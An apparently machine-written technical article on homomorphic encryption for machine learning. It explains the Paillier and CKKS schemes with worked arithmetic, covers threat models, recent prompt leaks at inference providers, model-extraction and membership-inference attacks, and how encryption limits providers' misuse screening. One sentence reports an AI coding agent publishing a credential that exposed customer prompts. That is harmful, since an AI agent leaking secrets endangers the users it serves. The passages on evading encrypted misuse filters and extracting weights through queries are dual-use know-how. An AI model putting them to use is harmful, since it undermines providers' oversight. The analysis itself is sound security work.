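# Homomorphic encryption in machine learning: encrypted inference, encrypted federated learning, and what they protect

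## How a computer calculates on data it cannot read

Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting them. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network cable, but a program has to decrypt the data before it can use them. With HE, the computer does arithmetic on encrypted numbers (ciphertexts) and produces another ciphertext. Whoever holds the decryption key can decrypt this result to get the answer that the same arithmetic would have given on the readable numbers (plaintexts), or in some schemes a close approximation of it.

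Schemes differ in how much arithmetic they allow. Additively homomorphic encryption supports adding encrypted numbers and multiplying them by known numbers. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) also supports multiplying encrypted numbers by each other, any number of times in succession. In principle, this is enough to run any program, because every logic gate can be built from AND and NOT, which for bits x and y are xy and 1 − x.

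### Clients, servers and keys

The usual setting has a client with private data and a server with computing power and, often, a model. Three kinds of key go with it:

- The secret key decrypts. The client generates it and keeps it. If the server gets a copy, the encryption protects nothing against the server.
- The public key encrypts. Anyone may have it.
- Evaluation keys let the server multiply two ciphertexts and rearrange the numbers inside one. They contain the secret key in encrypted form, so the server can use them without being able to decrypt anything. Additive schemes don't need them.

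Inference means running a trained model on a new input. Ordinarily the client sends the input over a secured connection, the server decrypts it, and the model runs on plaintext. A language model's server splits the text into tokens (word fragments), turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the numbers through a stack of layers made mostly of matrix multiplications, and uses the resulting scores to pick the next token. It repeats this process for each token of the answer. The operator can read the prompt, the answer and every intermediate value. With FHE, the client encrypts the input before sending it, the server combines the ciphertexts with its own unencrypted model weights, and the client decrypts the output. In the encrypted language-model systems that *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) surveys, the client also splits the text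 into tokens and converts them to numbers before encrypting them.

Federated learning trains a model on data that stays with the participants. A server, the aggregator, sends the current model to the clients, which might be a dozen hospitals or a million phones. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends back an update, which is a list of proposed changes to the model's weights. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and starts another round. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from an update, so the clients may want to encrypt their updates. The server only has to add the updates, and additively homomorphic encryption lets it do that without decrypting them. The clients either share one secret key or split it into pieces so that several of them must cooperate to decrypt.

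In *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms*, Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos (1978) imagined a small loan company that keeps its records on a rented computer and doesn't trust the computer's staff. The company could buy its own machine, decrypt only at its own office, persuade the rental firm to build a secure area into the processor, or find an encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted data. They sketched some candidates for the last option, but Rivest admitted in the discussion printed with the paper that none was very satisfactory. Gentry presented the first plausible scheme that adds and multiplies without limit in 2009, in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices*. In 2016 CryptoNets, a system from Microsoft Research, ran a small neural network on encrypted images of handwritten digits. A year later Cheon, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic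 of Approximate Numbers*, published CKKS (the authors' initials), which most encrypted machine learning now uses.

### Adding: Paillier with small numbers

*Public-Key Cryptosystems Based on Composite Degree Residuosity Classes* (Paillier, 1999) proposed an additive scheme simple enough to work by hand. It uses remainders, where "x mod n" means the remainder after dividing x by n.

The key holder picks two primes, here 5 and 7, and publishes their product n = 35 together with a base g, here 36. The secret is λ, the least common multiple of 5 − 1 and 7 − 1, which is 12. To encrypt a message m, the client picks a random number r that shares no factor with n and computes

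c = g^m · r^n mod n²

To decrypt, the key holder computes

m = L(c^λ mod n²) / L(g^λ mod n²) mod n, where L(u) = (u − 1)/n

With n² = 1225, adding 3 and 4 goes like this:

- The client encrypts 3 with r = 2. Since 36^3 = 106 and 2^35 = 18 (both mod 1225), the ciphertext is 106 · 18 mod 1225 = 683.
- The client encrypts 4 with r = 3. Here 36^4 = 141 and 3^35 = 607, and the ciphertext is 141 · 607 mod 1225 = 1062.
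- The server, which has neither 3 nor 4 nor λ, multiplies the ciphertexts: 683 · 1062 mod 1225 = 146.
- The key holder decrypts 146. First, 146^12 mod 1225 = 491, and L(491) = 490/35 = 14. Next, 36^12 mod 1225 = 421, and L(421) = 12. What remains is 14/12 mod 35. Because 12 · 3 = 36, which is 1 mod 35, dividing by 12 is the same as multiplying by 3, and 14 · 3 = 42 = 7 mod 35.

The server added the messages by multiplying the ciphertexts, which works because each message is an exponent of g. The product is g^3 · 2^35 · g^4 · 3^35 = g^7 · 6^35, which is what a client would get by encrypting 7 with r = 6.

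Decryption works because r^(nλ) = 1 mod n², so raising a ciphertext to the power λ removes the randomiser. For g = n + 1, this leaves (n + 1)^(mλ) = 1 + mλn mod n², since every further term of the expansion is a multiple of n². Applying L gives mλ, and dividing by the denominator, which is λ, gives m.

Without the randomiser, 3 would always encrypt to 106, and anyone could recover it by computing (106 − 1)/35 = 3. Even with another choice of g, an eavesdropper could encrypt every likely message with the public key and look for a match. So no scheme that always gives the same ciphertext for the same message can meet IND-CPA, the standard security definition. Paillier proved that the randomised scheme meets this definition if and only if it is hard to tell whether a number is an n-th power mod n². Anyone who can factor n can find λ and decrypt, so real systems use values of n with hundreds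 of digits instead of an easily factored number like 35.

The server can also multiply an encrypted number by a known one, by raising the ciphertext to that power. For example, 683² mod 1225 is 989, which decrypts to 6. The server can therefore compute a weighted sum of encrypted inputs if the weights are unencrypted, which is all a linear model computes. It cannot multiply two encrypted numbers together, so it cannot turn 683 and 1062, which encrypt 3 and 4, into an encryption of 12. Sums also wrap around at n, so in the toy scheme 20 + 20 gives 5. A real system converts its fractions to whole numbers and leaves enough room for the largest total it expects.

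### Hiding a number under noise

The schemes that also multiply rest on a different piece of mathematics, lattice problems, and on a deliberate small error. The ciphertext is a pair (a, b) with

b = −a·s + m + e mod q

where s is the secret key, a is a fresh random value that travels in the open, m is the message, q is a large public modulus, and e is a small random error, the noise. To decrypt, the key holder computes b + a·s. The two a·s terms cancel and m + e remains. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, who ran a seven-billion-parameter language model on partly encrypted prompts, write CKKS encryption in this form. In their account a, s, m and e are polynomials, typically with 2^16 = 65,536 coefficients.

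An example with single numbers shows the arithmetic, though it gives no security because an attacker can try every key. Let q = 1000 and s = 6. The client first multiplies each message by 10, the scale, so that the noise lands in the last digit. To encrypt 3 with a = 123 and e = 1, it computes b = −123 · 6 + 30 + 1 = −707, which is 293 mod 1000, so the ciphertext is (123, 293). Decryption gives 293 + 123 · 6 = 1031, which is 31 mod 1000, and dividing by the scale gives 3.1. In the same way, 4 encrypts to (456, 302) with e = −2 and decrypts to 3.8.

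Without noise, the scheme would be insecure. As OpenMined's *CKKS explained, Part 3*, a tutorial from a non-profit that builds privacy software, explains, each ciphertext of a known message would give one linear equation in the secret key s, and anyone with enough equations could solve for s by ordinary elimination. Adding a small unknown error to every equation turns this into the "learning with errors" problem, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently, even with a quantum computer. Using polynomials keeps the keys manageable, since a version built on plain vectors needs a public key that grows with the square of the secret key's length.

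A public key in this system is an encryption of zero, the pair (a, −a·s + e). To encrypt, a client multiplies both halves by one small random polynomial, adds fresh noise to each and adds the message to the second. (OpenMined skips the multiplication and adds the message straight to the public key. This keeps the algebra short, but with real data anyone could subtract the public key again and read the message.)

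The server adds the two ciphertexts half by half: (123 + 456, 293 + 302) = (579, 595). The key holder computes 595 + 579 · 6 = 4069, or 69 mod 1000, which means 6.9 instead of 7 because the errors 1 and −2 add up to −1. The server can also multiply a ciphertext by a known whole number. Five times the first ciphertext is (615, 465) mod 1000, which decrypts to 155, or 15.5 instead of 15, because the error is also multiplied by five.

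### Multiplying, and why the budget runs out

For two encrypted numbers, the server has to produce something that decrypts to (b₁ + a₁s)(b₂ + a₂s). Multiplied out, this is

b₁b₂ + (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)·s + a₁a₂·s²

The server can compute the three coefficients, b₁b₂, a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ and a₁a₂, from the ciphertexts alone. But the result has three parts, and decrypting it requires s² as well as s. Another multiplication would make the ciphertext even longer. To return it to two parts, the server uses an evaluation key, which is an encryption of s² under s, to combine the third part with the first two. This step, called relinearisation, adds a little noise.

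In the toy example, the two ciphertexts hold 31 and 38, and their product, 1178, is larger than q. The key holder would get 178 and could not tell that 1000 had been subtracted. The problem arises because multiplication squares the scale, from 10 to 100, and multiplies the noise by the message.

The solution is to start with a larger modulus and reduce it after each multiplication. With q = 100,000 the product 1178 fits, and at scale 100 it means 11.78, close to 12. The server then divides the whole ciphertext by 10 and rounds. This brings the scale back to 10 and reduces the noise, but it adds a small rounding error and shrinks the modulus to 10,000. After one more multiplication and division the modulus is 1000, and a third multiplication would overflow. In CKKS, this division is called rescaling, and the number of multiplications still available is called the ciphertext's level.

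Real moduli are large. OpenMined's *CKKS explained, Part 5* gives an example in which ten multiplications, with 30 bits of precision after the binary point and 10 bits before it, need a modulus of 30 · 10 + 40 = 340 bits. A larger modulus makes the noise relatively smaller, which makes the key easier to attack. Longer polynomials restore the security but slow down every operation. A designer therefore has to know roughly how many multiplications the calculation needs before choosing any parameters.

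The number of levels a computation uses depends on its depth, the longest chain of multiplications in which each takes the result of the one before. Raising x to the eighth power by squaring three times uses three levels. Adding a thousand ciphertexts uses none, and a thousand parallel multiplications use one. Multiplying by a known weight usually uses a level too, because the weight is a fraction and is encoded with its own scale factor.

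### Bootstrapping

A long calculation eventually reaches the bottom level. Someone with the secret key could then decrypt the ciphertext and encrypt it afresh. Bootstrapping gets the same effect on the server without revealing the secret key to it. Decryption is itself a calculation on the ciphertext and the key, so the server can run it using an encrypted copy of the key, which the client provides. The result is a new encryption of the same message.

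Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* explains how to keep computing on encrypted data with the analogy of a jeweller who has distrusted workers assemble rings inside locked gloveboxes. The gloves stiffen after a minute, too soon to finish a ring, so the jeweller gives each worker a second box with the key to the first locked inside it. The worker pushes the first box into the second through a one-way slot, unlocks it using the second box's gloves, and continues assembling the ring. This works only if unlocking the first box takes less than a minute and leaves some time to work on the ring. Similarly, an encryption scheme must be able to evaluate its own decryption and at least one further operation before it reaches the limit on how much it can compute.

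In the early schemes, ciphertexts ran out of room for noise, and bootstrapping replaced a large error with a smaller one. In CKKS, bootstrapping restores levels. The server takes a ciphertext whose modulus is nearly exhausted and treats it as one with a large modulus. Decryption would now give the message plus an unknown multiple of the old modulus, because the sum is no longer reduced modulo the old modulus. The server removes that multiple under encryption, using a polynomial that approximates a sine wave whose period is the old modulus. The procedure uses up many of the levels it restores and does not make the message more accurate. It is also slow, and Lim and colleagues describe it as frequently the dominant bottleneck in encrypted language-model inference, ahead of the multiplications and rotations.

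The simplest arrangement encrypts the secret key under its own public key, and the usual security proofs don't cover messages that depend on the key. Gentry notes that for most schemes this leads to no known attack, but that proving it safe is typically difficult. Designers generally accept its safety as an extra assumption.

### Slots and rotation

CKKS packs a whole vector into each polynomial, since using one to hold a single number would be wasteful. A polynomial with 65,536 coefficients has 32,768 slots, and one addition or multiplication acts on all of them at once. Each slot of the result depends only on the same slot of the inputs.

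Most useful calculations combine values from different slots, so the server needs a third operation, rotation, which shifts every value along by a chosen number of places. Suppose a ciphertext holds (1, 2, 3, 4) and the server wants the total. It rotates a copy by two places to get (3, 4, 1, 2) and adds it to the original, which gives (4, 6, 4, 6). It then rotates a copy of that result by one place to get (6, 4, 6, 4) and adds again, which gives (10, 10, 10, 10). This takes two rotations for four slots and fifteen for 32,768. A slot-by-slot multiplication followed by this kind of sum is a dot product, and matrix multiplication consists of dot products.

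Rotations take a lot of computation because shuffling the slots also changes the key needed to decrypt the ciphertext. The server has to convert the result back to the original key using a rotation key, one of the evaluation keys, and it needs a separate one for each distance it rotates by directly. Multiplying two ciphertexts requires a similar conversion, but multiplying a ciphertext by readable weights doesn't. This difference is a large part of why engineers work so hard on how they arrange data in the slots.

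CKKS supports only addition, multiplication and rotation, with no way to branch on an encrypted value. Rivest and colleagues pointed out in 1978 that if a server could encrypt numbers of its choosing and see which of two ciphertexts held the larger value, it could find any secret by binary search. The result of a comparison therefore has to stay encrypted, and the server can't use it to choose its next step. For the same reason, the server must process every input, because skipping some would reveal that they didn't matter, and it must fix the length of the output in advance. The layers of a neural network mostly fit these limits. The steps between them, such as setting negative values to zero, do not, so under CKKS they have to be replaced with polynomials, which uses up levels.

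### The main schemes

Paillier encryption lets a server add encrypted numbers but not multiply them together. Its plaintexts are whole numbers below the public modulus n, and each ciphertext is twice as long as n. Noise does not build up, so the server can add any number of ciphertexts as long as the sum of the plaintexts stays below n.

BGV and BFV (also named for their authors' initials) do exact arithmetic on whole numbers modulo a chosen number t, with many numbers packed into each ciphertext. BFV puts the message in the high digits and the noise in the low digits, while BGV puts the message in the low digits and makes the noise a multiple of t. In both schemes, decryption removes the noise completely unless it has grown too large, in which case the result is wrong.

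CKKS lets the noise slightly alter the message. Cheon and colleagues treat this change as another rounding error, like those in ordinary computer arithmetic on fractions, and show that a calculation loses at most one more bit of precision than it would unencrypted. Neural networks usually tolerate errors of that size, and CKKS suits their long chains of fractional multiplications because rescaling takes little computation.

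TFHE works on single bits or small integers and bootstraps after nearly every operation. Its design keeps each bootstrap to a fraction of a second. A bootstrap can also look the value up in a table, so TFHE can compute exactly the comparisons and other functions that CKKS can only approximate. TFHE packs little data into each ciphertext, which makes large matrix multiplications slow.

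## Decide who the attacker is and what must stay hidden

Homomorphic encryption hides data from everyone who lacks the secret key. In *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, Kun (2026) states that a program compiled with HEIR, Google's compiler for encrypted programs, reveals nothing about its inputs, outputs or intermediate values to the computer that runs it, unless someone breaks the cryptography. This guarantee covers only that computer and those values. A client also has to think about its own laptop, other clients, courts and anyone watching the network, and it may want to hide other facts. A threat model is a written list of these parties and facts, with a decision about each.

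### Writing the threat model

Take a hospital that wants a cloud model to sort discharge notes by urgency. Before it picks a scheme, it should be able to write down:

- What must stay hidden, and from whom. The hospital wants to hide the notes and the labels from the provider. The provider probably wants to hide its model's weights from the hospital.
- Who can reach the secret key. This includes backups. If a contractor backs up the hospital's workstation to the same cloud that runs the model, the cloud has the key.
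- What each party might do. An honest-but-curious provider runs the agreed calculation and studies everything it sees. A malicious one may also run a different calculation and return the wrong result, which encryption alone doesn't prevent.
- Who might cooperate. Two parties that are harmless separately may not be harmless together, for instance a server with the ciphertexts and a client with the key.
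- What may leak. Some things will, and it is better to choose them.
- How long the secret matters. Anyone who copies a ciphertext today can keep it until attacks improve.

The hospital might write: "The provider, its cloud host and anyone who breaks into either might copy everything on the server. They must not learn the text or label of any note for thirty years, but they may learn when the hospital sent a request and how large it was. Only the triage workstation holds the secret key. The hospital trusts the provider to run the model it advertises and has no technical way to check this."

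The survey *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter definition: only the client can read the prompt and the completion, end to end. That is a good first line for a threat model, but it leaves out the request times, the provider's weights and the correctness of the answer.

| Attacker | Does HE stop it? | Condition or exception |
|---|---|---|
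| Provider's staff | Yes | The client generates the secret key and never sends it to the provider |
| Cloud host | Yes, for the client's data | The model's weights usually sit unencrypted in the host's memory |
| Intruder who copies server memory | Yes, for the client's data | The key is in no log, backup or support tool that the intruder can also reach |
| Court order to the provider | Yes, for content | The provider can still hand over times and addresses, and the court can turn to the client |
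| Provider that keeps data against its promise | Yes, because it keeps only ciphertexts | The key stays secret and the parameters stay strong for as long as the data matter |
| Federated aggregator | Yes, for each client's update | Nobody who can decrypt helps the aggregator; the averaged model may still leak |
| Other clients | Only if they can't decrypt | Each client has its own key, or the clients split one key so that none can decrypt alone |
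| Client's own device | No | The device handles the readable data and holds the key |
| Paying client who studies the answers | No | Limits on the answers and on the number of queries make the attack harder |

The row on other clients is easy to get wrong, because sharing a key saves a lot of storage. All users of Bel-0, a research preview of an encrypted language model run by the company Belfort, share one secret key, because the server needs about 45 GB of evaluation keys for each secret key, according to Belfort's *Current limitations*. Belfort has published the seed that generates the key, so anyone who obtains a preview ciphertext can read it, and the company tells people to send only test data. Testers have also run the system with their own keys, so the shared key is a choice made for the preview. Hospitals that share one key for federated learning have a milder version of the same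 problem. The aggregator can't read their updates, but any of the hospitals can decrypt another's update if it intercepts the ciphertext.

The client's device is a harder case. Belfort notes that the user still has to trust the program on that device, because it handles the readable prompt and stores the key. The provider often writes that program. If it runs in a web page, the browser downloads it again on each visit, so a provider under pressure could serve one customer a version that sends the key back. Client software that outsiders can inspect and that doesn't update silently reduces this risk. Without such software, the client still relies on the provider's good behaviour, which encryption was meant to avoid.

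### How often servers expose prompts

Encrypted inference is worth the trouble only if data on inference servers do leak. The best recent evidence on this is an experiment by the industrial security company Dragos, described in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). Between July and November 2026, the researchers sent about two million prompts to AI services, each with a unique web link and fake login credentials, including Amazon cloud keys that gave no access. Since each planted secret appeared in only one prompt, any use of it showed that someone had read that prompt.

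Attackers had been inside three inference providers, in the earliest case since mid-July, and none of the three knew until researchers told them. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), in the largest breach the researchers had sent a couple of hundred planted keys to one provider during a few short windows in late October. The attacker took every request from those windows, including some that the provider had rejected before a model ran, so the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived. The attacker tried some of the keys within hours.

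Some of the stolen requests carried the zero data retention (ZDR) flag, which is supposed to mean that the provider doesn't store the prompt or the answer after processing. Deleting data afterwards can't stop an intruder from copying it on arrival. With HE, the intruder would have collected ciphertexts instead of readable prompts.

Other exposures happened without a break-in. On a marketplace that resells access to models, sellers offered the lowest prices, then logged and kept the requests they received. One seller, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. A router that customers used for other purposes had been quietly forwarding some of its traffic to this marketplace. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, fetched the links from more than half of the planted prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of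 those marked ZDR or "no data collection". One link turned up 24 days later in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. The researchers had disclosed only its first eight characters, so whoever posted it had a stored copy of the prompt.

OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many inference providers, responded on 22 November. The company said in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's entry point for one model. Some of these withdrawals were precautionary, so 125 is not a count of violations. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems. It had not named the three providers by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*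 (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net. The site's Chinese edition, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), covers a notice in which the AI company MiniMax admitted that its security monitoring had extracted web links from some forwarded requests, including ZDR ones, and had automatically opened some of them. MiniMax said it had switched this off on the affected routes and had found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties.

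The experiment shows that at least three providers had intruders, but not what share of providers that is or how many real customers lost data. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real requests too. The experiment probably undercounts intrusions, since a thief who reads a prompt but never uses the planted secret goes undetected. But part of the exposure came from intermediaries, which a client can avoid by dealing directly with the company that runs the model.

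Other providers had incidents in the same month. Together AI had stored samples of customers' prompts for software testing, and one of its AI coding agents published a credential that let an intruder download them (Faisal, 2026, *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*). Fireworks AI disclosed a second breach, which exposed some chats from the note-taking app Notion (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*). At NEAR AI, secure hardware did not stop an intruder from exploiting a flaw in the inference software running inside the protected environment. The intruder could have watched requests, including confidential ones, as they were processed (NEAR AI, 2026, *Security Incident Report*). Under FHE, an intruder in the inference software would see prompts only in encrypted form.

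Courts can also override a promise to delete. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers suing it over copyright wanted them as possible evidence. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. It exempted the Enterprise and Edu plans, and it did not affect ZDR customers because OpenAI had stored nothing for them. The duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. But the logs already saved stayed accessible, as Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, and OpenAI had to go on keeping data from flagged accounts. That December, OpenAI gave the court a sample of 20 million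 chat logs, down from the 120 million the publishers had requested, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*.

ZDR worked against this court order but failed against the intruders. HE would help against both, though against a court it mostly changes who gets the order. The provider would have only ciphertexts and connection records to hand over, so the publishers would have to go to each client for the key. Each client would then know about the order and could contest it.

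The evidence about provider staff is weaker. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action claiming that people at outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. No court has ruled on the claim.

### What the server still sees

Even if the encryption works perfectly, the server sees each request's size, when it arrives and the network address it comes from. If a law firm that normally sends ten documents a day sends four thousand on a Sunday night, an observer who follows the business news may guess that a merger is coming. Belfort lists this exposure as a limit that Bel-0 shares with any cloud service.

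Request size leaks less than it would without encryption. A ciphertext takes up the same space whether its slots are full or nearly empty, so the server can count the ciphertexts but can't tell how full they are. A client that always sends the same number of ciphertexts hides the length of its input entirely, but this adds traffic and computation.

Answer length is harder to hide. A language model normally stops when it produces a special end token, but a server working on encrypted data can't see that token. Either the server generates a fixed number of tokens every time, or the client decrypts tokens as they arrive and tells the server when to stop, which reveals the length. Bel-0 streams its answers token by token, and Belfort's figures imply roughly 9 kB of traffic per token, so anyone watching the connection can also estimate the length. Hiding it makes short answers much slower at current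 speeds. Bel-0 handles 513 tokens per request, including up to 128 for the prompt. At 1.7 tokens per second, a 100-token answer takes about a minute, but padding every answer to the remaining 385 tokens would make each one take almost four minutes.

A client could hide its network address behind a relay, but the server would often recognise it anyway. To compute on a ciphertext, the server needs the evaluation keys that belong to the same secret key, so it has to know which keys to load. It can therefore link requests from the same client, even if it never learns the client's name. Sharing a secret key among many clients would remove the link, but then the clients could read each other's data.

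Homomorphic encryption also doesn't protect data sent to tools outside the encrypted calculation. If the client decrypts an answer and passes part of it to a search engine, the search engine receives that part in plaintext. Similarly, OpenRouter warns in its documentation that its zero data retention (ZDR) setting doesn't cover plugins such as web search.

The client's reaction to the decrypted answer may also reveal that answer. If a bank uses an encrypted fraud model and blocks a card within seconds, anyone who can see both the request and the blocked card can infer what the model returned. Under CKKS, sharing decrypted results with the server, for example in a support request, is also risky because the small errors in those results can help an attacker find the secret key.

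### What a paying client can learn from the answers

HE protects the client's data from the server, but it does much less to protect the server's model from the client, who is entitled to decrypt the answers.

Suppose a lender sells credit scores from a linear model with two inputs, score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. A client who encrypts the inputs (0, 0) gets back b, while (1, 0) returns b + w₁ and (0, 1) returns b + w₂. These three queries reveal the whole model, and a linear model with 82 inputs needs only 83. The attack also works without encryption, but an ordinary server could reject implausible inputs, such as an income of 1 and an age of 0. A server that sees only encrypted inputs can't easily do this. The client can also extract several weights with one query. If b is 0 and the weights are whole numbers below 1000, the inputs (1, 1000) reveal both weights. For example, weights of 3 and 7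 give 7003.

Neural networks take more queries because their answers are not a simple sum of the weights. One of Kun's demonstrations is a card-fraud detector with 82 inputs and layers of 128, 64 and 2 units, or about 19,000 weights. Each query returns two scores, so around 9,500 queries give as many equations as unknowns. Kun reports two seconds per query on a single processor thread, so those queries would take a little over five hours. This is only a rough guide, since the equations are nonlinear and solving them could take far more data. Attackers may instead train their own model to imitate the answers.

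A language model server that returns the full list of scores, rather than only the chosen token, can expose the model's last layer to the client. That layer multiplies d internal numbers by a fixed matrix W to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same d columns of W, where d is typically a few thousand and the vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens. A client who collects a few more than d lists can work out d and then recover W up to an unknown change of coordinates. Choosing the token on the server prevents this, but it requires comparisons, which CKKS can only approximate, so it is tempting to return the scores and let the client choose.

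The returned ciphertext can reveal the server's weights as well as the answer. In the toy lattice scheme, the client's ciphertext was (123, 293), and the server multiplied it by a weight of 5 to get (615, 465). The client knows 123, so it can divide 615 by 123 to get the weight without decrypting anything. In a real scheme, the first half is a polynomial with up to 65,536 coefficients. If the server returns a plain weighted sum of a few hundred ciphertexts, the client gets far more equations than there are weights and can solve for them. The server can prevent this by adding a fresh encryption of zero, which hides the pattern in the first half, and enough extra noise to hide the weights' effect on the errors. In deeper models, rescaling and bootstrapping obscure the pattern, but this doesn't prove that the weights stay secret.

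An attacker can also use a model's answers to infer who was in the training data, which is called membership inference. Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. An attacker who already has a person's record runs it through the model and compares its confidence with that of similar models trained without the record. If the similar models give the person's true diagnosis a probability of around 0.6 and the provider's model gives 0.99, the record was probably in the training set. If the provider trained the model only on patients of an HIV clinic, membership alone reveals a diagnosis.

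Several measures limit these attacks:

- The server can return less, such as a label instead of a score, or a rounded score. It has to do the rounding under encryption, since the client is the attacker, and under CKKS this uses up levels.
- The server can limit the number of queries. It can still count ciphertexts, but if the packing puts a different customer in each slot, one CKKS ciphertext carries up to 32,768 queries, and the limit has to allow for that.
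- The provider can train with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that including or leaving out any one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 1, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record was in the training set can't get above about 73%. The noise costs accuracy, and it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model.

If the provider's model is already public, there are no weights to steal. Bel-0 runs Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download.

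### Prompts that the provider cannot screen

A provider that can't read prompts can't check them for misuse. Under ordinary zero data retention, the provider's software still analyses each prompt before discarding it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. But leading labs think checking requests one at a time is no longer enough. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that some serious risks show up only across several interactions, such as when someone keeps probing the safeguards or spreads a project over many accounts. Anthropic went further and required business customers to accept 30 days of retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

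Both companies have since proposed compromises. In OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related requests, and OpenAI staff see only the type and severity of the activity. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, and Help Net Security reports that alerts go to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads them. Neither proposal uses HE. Both keep content from the companies' employees, but the model and the automated checks still work on readable text, which an intruder on the inference server could also read.

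With HE, the provider could run the misuse classifier on the encrypted prompt, but the verdict would also be encrypted, and only the client could decrypt it. The server can still block the answer. If f is 1 for a forbidden prompt and 0 otherwise, the server multiplies every value of the answer by 1 − f, so the answer to a forbidden prompt decrypts to zeros. This requires extra computation to run the classifier and turn its score into exactly 0 or 1. The provider also can't ban anyone, because it never learns which prompts were blocked, and a determined user can keep rewording a prompt until it gets through. Screening on the client's device takes less computation, but a user who intends harm controls that device and can bypass the screening. Splitting the key so that a third party could help decrypt only the verdict would let the provider learn it, but the same third party could then help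 decrypt the prompt.

Legal duties are also a problem. US law requires AI providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, but a provider that sees only ciphertexts can't identify it. OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review even for customers with zero data retention, which would not be possible if the images were encrypted.

Losing the provider's ability to monitor for misuse matters little for Bel-0, since someone who wants to misuse Llama 3.1 8B can run it on their own hardware. It would matter much more for a closed model with dangerous capabilities, whose provider would have to rely mainly on vetting customers and limiting what the model can do.

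## Choose a scheme and set its parameters

The arithmetic that the server has to do settles most of the choice between schemes. A designer can go through these questions in order and stop at the first yes:

- Does the server only add encrypted numbers, or multiply them by known ones? Paillier works, and so does a lattice scheme with parameters too small for multiplying ciphertexts together.
- Do comparisons, table lookups or logic on small numbers make up most of the work? TFHE.
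- Do the results have to be exact whole numbers? BFV or BGV.
- Is the calculation a long chain of additions and multiplications on fractions, as in most neural networks? CKKS.

If the data must stay secret for decades, as in the hospital's threat model, Paillier is unsuitable because a large quantum computer could break it.

### What speaks for and against each scheme

Paillier suits a client that sends a few numbers. With a 3072-bit key, one ciphertext takes 768 bytes, and the designer has no evaluation keys to store and no noise to track. For a million values, Paillier with one value per ciphertext takes 768 MB, while a lattice scheme with N = 4096 coefficients per polynomial and a 60-bit modulus takes 30 MB. Each lattice ciphertext takes 61 kB and holds 2048 values. Packing many small values into each Paillier plaintext can close that gap, but encryption still needs exponentiation on very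 large numbers, which is much slower than a lattice scheme's polynomial arithmetic.

Narasimhan (2026), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, uses CKKS for sums of this kind. Several sites jointly fit a survival model. Each site computes its contribution on unencrypted records and encrypts only the result, and an aggregator adds up the ciphertexts. This takes a depth of one, and an ordinary optimiser in R works on the decrypted totals without modification. However, CKKS can't represent a missing value, so when a site can't evaluate its contribution, the software notifies the aggregator in plaintext.

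BFV and BGV suit counts, cross-tabulations and other tasks that need exact answers. *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption*, by Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues, gives sample settings for Microsoft's SEAL library. With N = 16,384 and whole numbers modulo a 20-bit t, BFV supports ten multiplications in a row and BGV eight. If a network layer adds 100 products of 8-bit numbers, though, the total can reach 100 · 127 · 127, or about 1.6 million, which overflows a 20-bit t. CKKS would drop the low digits by rescaling, but BFV and BGV keep them all, so each further layer needs a larger t, which leaves less room for noise.

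TFHE is the natural choice for decision trees and other models made of comparisons, but its ciphertexts are large for the data they carry. In one of Bossuat and colleagues' sample settings, a ciphertext consists of 842 numbers of 64 bits each, about 6.7 kB, and carries four bits of data. Each bootstrap also has a small chance of returning a wrong value, from 2^-40 to 2^-220 across their TFHE settings. At 2^-40, a network that bootstraps a million times per input would make an error on about one input in a million. A designer should choose the failure rate according to the number of bootstraps rather than accept a default unchecked.

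For neural networks, the benefits of packing and rescaling in CKKS usually outweigh the drawbacks of its approximate output and lack of exact comparisons. If anyone besides the key holder will see the decrypted results, the key holder has to add extra noise to them, which makes them somewhat less precise.

### How ring degree, modulus and security trade off

The lattice schemes share two main settings, the ring degree N, which is the number of coefficients in each polynomial, and the modulus q. A larger q allows more multiplications but weakens security, and a larger N restores that security.

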